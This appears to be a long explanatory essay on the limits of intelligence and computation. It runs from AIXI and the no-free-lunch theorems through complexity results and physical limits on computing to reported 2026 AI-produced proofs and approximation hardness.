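The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, objects to basing the weights on program length at all.

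More exploration would make an agent less dependent on its prior. An agent called BayesExp explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it could meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad.

### No free lunch

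Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does better than average on one class of problems, its results on other problems cancel out the advantage. This appears to imply that all agents are equally capable, but the theorems assume that every possible problem has equal weight.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight equally likely arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one coin. Whichever two it opens, both are empty in two of the eight arrangements, so it succeeds in six. Choosing the second box based on what the first contained does not change its chances, because the contents of one box carry no information about the others.

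Now suppose that box 2 always has the same contents as box 1. Only four arrangements remain. Opening boxes 1 and 2 reveals a coin in two of these arrangements, while opening boxes 1 and 3 reveals a coin in three of them. A good strategy now exists because the problems have some structure.

When the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the positions in any problem produces another problem in the set (Igel and Toussaint, 2003, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*). The four arrangements fail this test, since exchanging the labels of boxes 2 and 3 can break the match between boxes 1 and 2. A set of smooth landscapes also fails, because shuffling the points of a hillside destroys the slope. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problem classes found in practice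 are unlikely to meet the condition.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew on these theorems in a 2017 essay against superintelligence, later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He recognized that they weight all problems equally, so he relied on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He compared superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other species in that species' own habitat. It would have to tolerate more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution cannot produce such an organism, even though it can be defined. Hoel also expected specialists to outcompete any mind that was fairly good at everything.

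A reader replied that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a system that already uses its resources as well as possible, and people may be far from that point. The reader added that software can reorganize itself for each new task, which an animal's body cannot do. Hoel has since conceded that individual agents now do well across many tasks, and he expects AI of human-level generality in his lifetime, but he still believes that "true superintelligence is impossible". His comparison with the organism is a good argument against the possibility of a system that is best at everything, but a system could be far better than people at nearly everything and still lose to a specialist at each task.

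But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasizes that pointing out that the real world has structure does not settle which method is best. If box 3 matched box 1 instead, opening boxes 1 and 2 would be the better strategy. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert applies this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the learning method that did best on data kept aside for testing. Over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst would work just as well. Few scientists would consider doing that, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

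Solomonoff's preference for short programs is also an assumption about which problems are likely. Wolpert denies that such a preference refutes his no-free-lunch theorems, since it replaces equal weights on all problems with unequal ones. But equal weights are a strange choice. Hardly any strings can be compressed much, so a world drawn at random from all the possibilities would almost certainly look like noise. No agent could learn anything in such a world, and people could not have evolved there.

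### Many abilities and general intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thinks intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but squirrels are dim in other ways. Kelly does not believe anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expects machines to exceed people in many respects, but he does not expect any single machine to do better at everything people do. He also argues that each ability must have a limit, and asks how anyone knows that people are not already at the maximum.

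Intelligences can be compared even if intelligence has many dimensions. If one box is longer, wider and taller than another, it is bigger, however one combines the three measurements. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence similarly grades each domain separately. Kelly predicts that no machine will meet such a standard, based on the engineer's rule that a general-purpose tool never outperforms specialized ones. But a general machine would only have to outperform human beings, who are not a set of specialized tools either.

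In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed over whether even human intelligence is general, The Decoder reported. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He said humans are specialized, though they think of themselves as general, and cited their weakness at chess. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no free lunch theorem means any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess.

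LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. People feel general, they argue, only because they cannot see what they are missing. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

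The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun is describing what it can do with the resources it has, so both claims could be true. LeCun's position also doesn't imply that people are hard to surpass. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to fill the gaps where humans are incapable.

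Their case against universal intelligence is weaker. They argue that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost none left for each. This assumes that the system divides its effort equally and that no skill is useful for more than one task, but an agent that learns to count can use counting in many environments. The Legg-Hutter score also gives very little weight to environments that only long programs can describe, so an agent can neglect nearly all of them and barely lower its score.

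### Why computable agents have no best member

AIXI has the highest score on the Legg-Hutter scale for a given reference machine, but it is not computable. Leike and Hutter showed that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. One way is to store AIXI's actions for every history up to a certain length, since rewards far in the future count for very little. Such a table exists, although there is no general method for working out its contents. A longer table gets closer still, so there is no highest-scoring computable agent.

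Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the score, had already found a similar result for prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines a predictor as universally reliable if it eventually converges on the correct predictions for every computable pattern. Solomonoff's method meets this standard but cannot be computed. Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable predictor can meet it.

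For any program p that reads the bits so far and predicts the next one, there is a computable sequence on which p is wrong about every bit. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of p's prediction, and the sequence is computable because p is. For example, if p first predicts 0 and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. P gets every bit wrong even though the pattern is easy to continue. Making the predictor probabilistic does not help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

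It is easy to repair p for this one sequence. The new predictor expects 1, 0, 1, 0 for as long as the data fit, and switches to p's rule as soon as they do not. It eventually predicts every sequence that p could learn, as well as the alternating one. But it gets every term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 wrong. Each such repair produces a predictor that can learn strictly more than the one before, and that can itself be repaired to learn more.

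Legg also worked out how large the better predictors must be. The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a short loop that reverses each prediction. If the loop takes 100 bits, a predictor of 10,000 bits must fail on some sequence whose program is at most 10,100 bits long. To learn every sequence whose program is at most a million bits long, a predictor must be nearly a million bits long. A small predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random bits followed by zeros forever, because it only has to predict correctly from some point on.

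A further theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Suppose a program searches through all proofs until it finds one that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then outputs that predictor. The program is short because it needs little more than the number n. But Legg had shown that no short program can produce such a predictor. So above some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of proof system and machine, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power, although such predictors exist. Legg concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly an experimental activity. He extended the results to agents, which have to predict the rewards of their actions.

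The theorems are less discouraging about ordinary data. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor with unlimited time can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute can defeat it. The problem returns if the predictor's time is limited, because producing the opposite of each prediction takes hardly longer than running the predictor. An opponent with a copy of the predictor and a slightly faster computer could defeat it this way in practice.

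Even a single problem may have no best program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved his speed-up theorem, which applies to any computable amount of speed-up. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem for which any program can be replaced with one that is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large enough input, the second takes at most 1,000. A third program is exponentially faster than the second, and so on without end, although each may need larger inputs before its advantage appears.

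Blum constructed the problem by going through a list of all programs and setting the answers so that any program that finishes too quickly gets one wrong. Checking the programs at the start of the list takes the longest. A solver can skip those checks by storing the outcomes for the first hundred programs, and storing the first thousand saves more time. There is always a longer table that makes the solver faster. Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. Most everyday problems don't allow such endless speedups. For instance, sorting a list of n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and known methods come close to that minimum.

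### Comparisons that do not need a top

These results still allow a clear comparison between two particular agents on a stated set of tasks. If system A does at least as well as system B on each of a thousand tasks, and better on some, A ranks at least as high as B under every weighting of those tasks. If instead A is better on 990 and B on ten, by equal margins, B comes out ahead only if its ten tasks carry more than half the total weight. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

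A threshold relative to people requires only this kind of comparison. The test that Genewein and colleagues propose does not depend on whether a best possible agent exists or what units its score would have. Someone still has to choose the tasks. People outperform squirrels on every task in a list of paid human occupations, but neither species ranks above the other if the list also includes remembering where thousands of acorns are.

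## Exact planning and inference need exponential search

AIXI is incomputable because its hypotheses include every possible program. An agent that uses a finite model of its world, with every probability specified, avoids this problem. Like AIXI, it must still infer what is probably true from its observations and plan what to do next. A program can do both exactly, except for some planning problems with no time limit, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

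### Exact inference

Computer scientists often write such a model as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with an arrow from each fact to the ones it directly affects. In a medical network, arrows might run from "flu" and "pneumonia" to "fever", with a table giving the probability of fever for each combination of the two diseases. To find the probability that a feverish patient has pneumonia, a program can go through every combination of diseases and add up the probabilities, given the fever, of those that include pneumonia. Each added disease doubles the number of combinations, from four with two diseases to about a trillion with 40.

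In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. He showed that a fast method for inference would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT was already known to be NP-hard.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, gives positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. For example, with three switches and the clauses "x is on, or y is on, or z is on" and "x is off, or y is off, or z is off", six of the eight settings satisfy both clauses, since only all-on and all-off fail. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings.

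This becomes an inference problem if a fair coin decides the position of each switch. The network then needs a fact for each clause and a chain of facts, each recording whether all the clauses so far hold. The probability that the last fact in the chain is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, which is 6/8 here. That probability is zero only if the clauses have no solution, so a program that computes it also solves 3-SAT. The exact probability also gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions is probably much harder than finding out whether there is one.

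Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case. If the arrows never connect two facts by more than one route, a program can pass probabilities along them and finish quickly, even with thousands of facts.

### Exact planning

Planning can be even harder. The table lists some standard results alongside Cooper's. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

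| Exact task | Difficulty | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | NP: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| Planning with hidden information, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | A program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Perfect play in chess or Go on boards of any size | EXPTIME-complete | A program can solve the problem in exponential time |
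| Planning for a team whose members see different things | NEXP-complete | A program can check a proposed solution in exponential time |
| Planning with hidden information, no time limit | Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case |

Hidden information makes planning difficult because the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose a doctor either tests or treats a patient each day and then sees one of two results. Each day can go in four ways, so ten days have about a million possible histories and 100 days have about 10⁶⁰. An exact planner can average over results and choose the best action at every branching point, as in AIXI's formula. This takes an enormous amount of time but little memory, because the planner can work through the branches one at a time, discarding each one afterwards. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in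 1987 that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete.

With no limit on the number of steps, the planner has no last step to work backwards from. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a stated probability. But if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed percentage, a program can ignore the distant future and find a plan within any chosen margin of the best.

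Planning for a team is difficult for a different reason, because one member's best action can depend on what the others will do. If two rescue robots cannot communicate, what one should do after seeing smoke depends on what the other will do after whatever it sees, so the planner has to consider complete plans instead of settling one branch at a time. With two possible observations a day, a 20-day plan for one robot contains about a million instructions. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete even with two members.

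The theorems about chess and Go cover boards of any size, because the time needed for a board of fixed size is constant. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, and John Robson proved the same for Go under the Japanese rules in 1983.

The results for these games and for teams do not depend on whether P equals NP. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs given enough extra time can solve more problems. Some problems in EXPTIME therefore have no polynomial-time method, and chess on large boards is at least as hard as any of them. Nobody has proved that NP or PSPACE contains such problems. The chess theorem does not show how hard the ordinary 8-by-8 game is, so a compact program that plays it perfectly and quickly might exist.

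### How much computing the universe allows

Exponential running time is a serious obstacle only if computing power runs out, and physics puts some limits on that power. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that tried every setting of 200 on-off switches and erased one bit for each setting would need the Sun's entire output for about 380,000 years. But a computer can in principle avoid this limit by undoing its intermediate steps instead of erasing them.

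Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on speed in 1962. By his argument, a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein's limit of 1981 concerns storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h divided by 2π. A one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram could hold about 10⁴² bits.

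In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if it used all of its energy for computing, but it would have to be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Two years later he estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

If each of those operations could test one complete setting of n switches, the search could cover all 2ⁿ settings only if 2ⁿ is at most 10¹²⁰. This limits n to 120 / log₁₀ 2, or about 400. A second universe would allow one more switch. Even 10⁸⁰ universes, one for each atom in this one, would only raise the limit to about 660.

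This limit applies to exhaustive search, and a better method can go much further with the same resources. By 2011, researchers had a randomized method for 3-SAT that is guaranteed to take about 1.307ⁿ steps for n switches. With 10¹²⁰ operations, it could handle about 1,030 switches. Exhaustive search would need about 10¹⁹⁰ times as many operations to do the same.

The figures for 3-SAT show that a cleverer method achieved what no amount of hardware could. This is evidence against an argument that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy repeats from his earlier work in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argues that, if P and NP differ, improvements on certain problems will come from extra hardware and not from higher intelligence. The best quantum method known for searching 2ⁿ possibilities, published by Lov Grover in 1996, takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which casts doubt on Yampolskiy's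 suggestion that quantum computers would avoid most limits of this kind. It would raise the limit from 400 switches to about 800. Other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if all it can do is test candidates.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Perfect chess on large boards provably takes exponential time, so no later discovery can remove that limit. The limit on exact inference is conjectured, because it rests on the unproved assumption that P and NP are different. Practical limits, such as the largest formula a data centre can handle this year, depend on the best available methods and machines. The recent history of 3-SAT involves both a conjectured limit and a practical one.

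Exhaustive search for 3-SAT takes 2ⁿ steps, and the randomized method of 2011 takes about 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Lowering the coefficient of n in the exponent from 1 to 0.39 is consistent with ETH. Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that algorithms can bring this coefficient below any positive value.

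Researchers used ETH to argue that many other problems were hard. A stronger version is, roughly, that exhaustive search is close to optimal when clauses can be long. The evidence for ETH was thin. Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explained why he believed it in a draft post, which he included about two years later in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. For P ≠ NP, he had the further reason that a fast method for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. He wanted a similar theorem for ETH but doubted that one was possible.

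On 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of text with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs for the proof checker Lean. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes

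2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O means that the exponent may also include some fixed constant. Both algorithms count solutions as well as finding out whether there are any, so they would also give the exact probability in the coin-and-clause network that links 3-SAT to inference.

Ignoring the constant, the exponent divided by n is log log n / √(log n). This ratio falls to zero as n grows, which is why ETH is false, but it falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 (2¹⁶) switches, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. The older method, at 0.39, would remain better up to about 2⁵⁶⁰ switches. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down a formula that large.

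The actual constants put the crossover point much further out. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, analyzed OpenAI's algorithm in his note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). He found that the version that achieves the stated running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. He also found that the simpler version, in the main text of OpenAI's paper, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

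Better engineering seems unable to close this gap. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looks for the smallest input on which an algorithm of Anthropic's type could beat the best older method. Each level of the construction squares the size of the problem but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor. The paper estimates that no algorithm of this type helps with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. An algorithm based on a different idea might still do better.

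The refutation also leaves many problems as hard as before. Other problems gain a subexponential method because a program can translate them into 3-SAT without adding many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network of n points. If the chosen points must also be connected to one another, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, which makes the new running time worse than trying all 2ⁿ sets of points. Fortnow notes that the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n towns, gains nothing for a similar reason. Its best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

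The Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, may take ETH's place. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute it, and would let 10¹²⁰ operations handle about 160,000 switches instead of 400. The new algorithms are nowhere near that fast. Brunner and colleagues also show that many of the old hardness results still hold, in a weaker form, if we assume this hypothesis instead of ETH.

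Two similar conjectures also failed in October. One was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n towns takes essentially n³ steps, and the other was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Gasarch reports that Anthropic reduced these to n^2.9995 and n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the second improvement would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method had no overhead. Conjectures about exact running times have therefore proved mathematically unreliable, but so far they are still a good guide to what computers can do.

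### Limits proved for arithmetic

In November 2026, AI systems proved two major lower bounds, theorems that every method of a certain type needs at least a given number of steps. Both apply to arithmetic circuits, which combine the input numbers using operations such as addition and multiplication. These circuits cannot examine a number's individual digits or do something different depending on whether a number is zero.

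One of the theorems concerns multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969 by sharing work between entries, and later researchers slowly lowered the exponent. Earlier in 2026 the best known exponent was 2.371339, and Alman and Li (2026) noted that researchers often conjectured the true value to be 2. It cannot be lower, because the answer has n² entries.

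In early October, OpenAI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 as part of a release of 722 manuscripts, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). On 24 November it proved that 2.25 is the exact value. Doubling the matrix size n multiplies the work by 8 with the school method and by 7 with Strassen's. With the best methods, the factor approaches about 4.76 as n grows. It would have approached 4 if the exponent had been 2.

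*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines OpenAI's argument. The company's model assumed that an algorithm with a lower exponent existed and showed how to use it to compress a certain type of network repeatedly. The network would eventually become smaller than another theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist. Under the resulting bound, an arithmetic circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n by n matrices of any size from 2 by 2 upwards, even if additions are not counted. Maier notes that this does not change practical computing, because the exponent describes how operation counts grow, not how fast a given machine runs.

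However, a computer works on bits and can do things that an arithmetic circuit cannot. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch notes that nobody has proved the same bound for Boolean circuits, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT. He says most people expect it to hold for them too.

The other theorem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns a problem much closer to exact inference. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, illustrates it with the 3-by-3 matrix that contains the numbers 1 to 9 in order. There are six ways to choose one number from each row so that no two of them share a column. Multiplying the three numbers in each choice gives six products. The determinant adds three of these products and subtracts the other three:

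45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0.

Replacing every minus sign with a plus gives the permanent, which is 450. A polynomial-size arithmetic circuit can compute the determinant, because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Nobody knows a fast method for the permanent.

Suppose each row of a matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the matrix is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing such permanents is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A fast program for computing them would therefore also make exact inference in Bayesian networks fast.

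Valiant also defined VP and VNP, which are roughly the arithmetic counterparts of P and NP. VP contains the families of formulas, such as the determinant, that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of exponentially many such terms, including the permanent. Anthropic proved on 23 November that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least

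2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

operations, where the Ω again allows for a constant factor in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial, so the permanent is not in VP. OpenAI published a slightly weaker bound the same day. Both results apply to nearly all number systems, including ordinary real numbers. The exceptions are those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

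The proved bound is still very low. If the hidden constant is 1, it exceeds n² when n is above 256, but exceeds n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits use about 2ⁿ operations, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The theorem rules out polynomial-size circuits, but for any n that people could use, it allows circuits far smaller than the known ones.

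### P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives a reason to think that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs. A program can test whether an arithmetic circuit always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers, because a circuit that doesn't always output zero will rarely do so on random inputs. But it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a simple circuit of AND and OR gates output "true". A program that works on bits might also compute permanents quickly by a method with no arithmetic equivalent.

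P versus NP is therefore still open. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96 per cent after VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but the two disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow says in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, by human or machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks mathematicians have no good approach to that. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. The reader added that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres must once have looked hopeless too, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement,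 but mathematicians eventually proved it.

Aaronson changed his mind about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved after a proof appeared that the matrix multiplication exponent is above 2. He had never expected that result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), posted the day after the proof appeared, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The result is good evidence that experts are unreliable at judging how hard a problem is, but it does not provide a method that works outside arithmetic circuits.

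Proving either P = NP or P ≠ NP might make little practical difference. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove that P = NP, but it would take 10²⁰⁰ steps on a formula with 100 variables, far more than Lloyd's limit for the universe. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people want to solve.

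## Approximate answers and ordinary cases

A fast program can still be useful if it finds a solution close to the best, or if it finds the best one for the inputs people have in practice. For many problems, computer scientists now know exactly how good a fast approximation can be in the worst case, but they understand much less about why ordinary inputs are often easy.

### Cutting a network in two

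Max-Cut is a standard test for approximation methods. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A school faces this kind of problem when it divides pupils into two classes to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard.

Assigning each point to one of two groups by coin toss separates the ends of any given link half the time, so on average it cuts half the links. Since no division can cut more than all the links, random assignment averages at least half the best possible value in every network, which gives it an approximation ratio of 0.5.

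In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the ratio to about 0.878. Their method starts with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original. Instead of joining one of two groups, each point gets an arrow of length 1 that may point in any direction, in a space with many dimensions. A link whose two arrows form an angle θ counts as

(1 − cos θ) / 2,

which is 1 if the arrows are opposite and 0 if they are the same. A program can find the arrows with the highest total in polynomial time, to any accuracy. This total is never below the size of the best cut, because an ordinary division is the special case in which all the arrows lie along one line.

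The program then slices the space in half at random, through the centre, and groups the points by the side their arrows are on. The slice separates two arrows at an angle θ to each other with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the link's value in the relaxation is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742, the value is 0.845 and the ratio is 0.878. Every link therefore keeps at least 87.8 per cent of its value on average.

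Five points joined in a ring show how the relaxation can overestimate. A trip round the ring must change groups an even number of times to end in the group where it started, so the best cut has 4 links. In the relaxation, neighbouring arrows can be 144° apart, so each link counts as 0.9045 and the total is about 4.52. A random slice cuts each link with probability 144/180, or 0.8, which makes 4 links on average. Since no cut has more than 4, every slice must cut exactly 4. The method therefore finds the best division, and the total of 4.52 shows that no division can be better, because a cut is a whole number of links and cannot exceed that total.

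### Where approximation becomes hard

A reader normally has to check a formal proof from beginning to end, because a single false step could be anywhere. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which computer scientists proved in 1992, gives a way to rewrite any proof so that a reader can spot-check it. The reader picks a few places at random and looks only at the letters there. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof, any attempt at one, however long, fails with at least some fixed probability. The reader can repeat the check to make the chance of accepting a false proof as small as they like.

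The theorem matters for approximation because each possible spot-check is a condition on a few letters. Suppose a program searches for letters that meet as many of these conditions as possible. If the statement has a proof of a given length, some choice of letters meets all of them. If not, every choice breaks at least a fixed share, say 10 per cent. A fast method that always got within 5 per cent of the best possible number could therefore be used to decide whether the statement has such a proof, which is an NP-hard problem.

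Johan Håstad found the exact limit for one such problem in 1997. In Max-3-SAT, the task is to set on-off switches to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If each clause involves three different switches, only one of their eight combinations violates it, so setting every switch by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even for formulas in which some setting satisfies every clause. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 88 per cent on all such formulas, so the best such method has essentially the same worst-case guarantee as tossing coins.

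Some problems that are NP-hard to solve exactly are much easier to approximate than others. Choosing the most valuable load for a van with a weight limit is NP-hard, but a program can get within 1 per cent of the best value, or any other fixed margin, in polynomial time. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee finding a group of mutual friends in a social network that is at least a fixed fraction of the size of the largest such group, however small that fraction is.

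The limit for the travelling-salesman problem is still unknown. In the usual version, going directly from one town to another is never longer than going through a third. Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method in 1976 that never gives a tour more than 1.5 times the shortest length. Gasarch recounts on Computational Complexity that Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ in 2020. If the shortest tour is 1,000 kilometres long, this lowers the guaranteed maximum by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Klein told Gasarch that he thinks the true limit is 4/3.

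### The Unique Games theorem

For Max-Cut, Håstad's methods showed only that achieving a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Nobody knew whether a fast method could do better than 0.878. The answer depends on a conjecture that Subhash Khot made in 2002.

Suppose each point in a network must get one of 100 colours, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. This is called a unique game. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from link to link, and starting again with another colour if they conflict. In a connected network, this takes at most 100 attempts. But if even the best colouring breaks 1 per cent of the rules, this method soon leads to errors, and nobody can tell which rules to ignore.

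Khot conjectured that these games are hard to approximate even very roughly. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact form. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed number of colours and a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into unique games. The translation turns a formula with a solution into a game in which some colouring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules, and a formula without one into a game in which no colouring obeys more than δ of them. When ε and δ are both 0.01, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some colouring obeys at least 99 per cent of the rules from games in which no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent.

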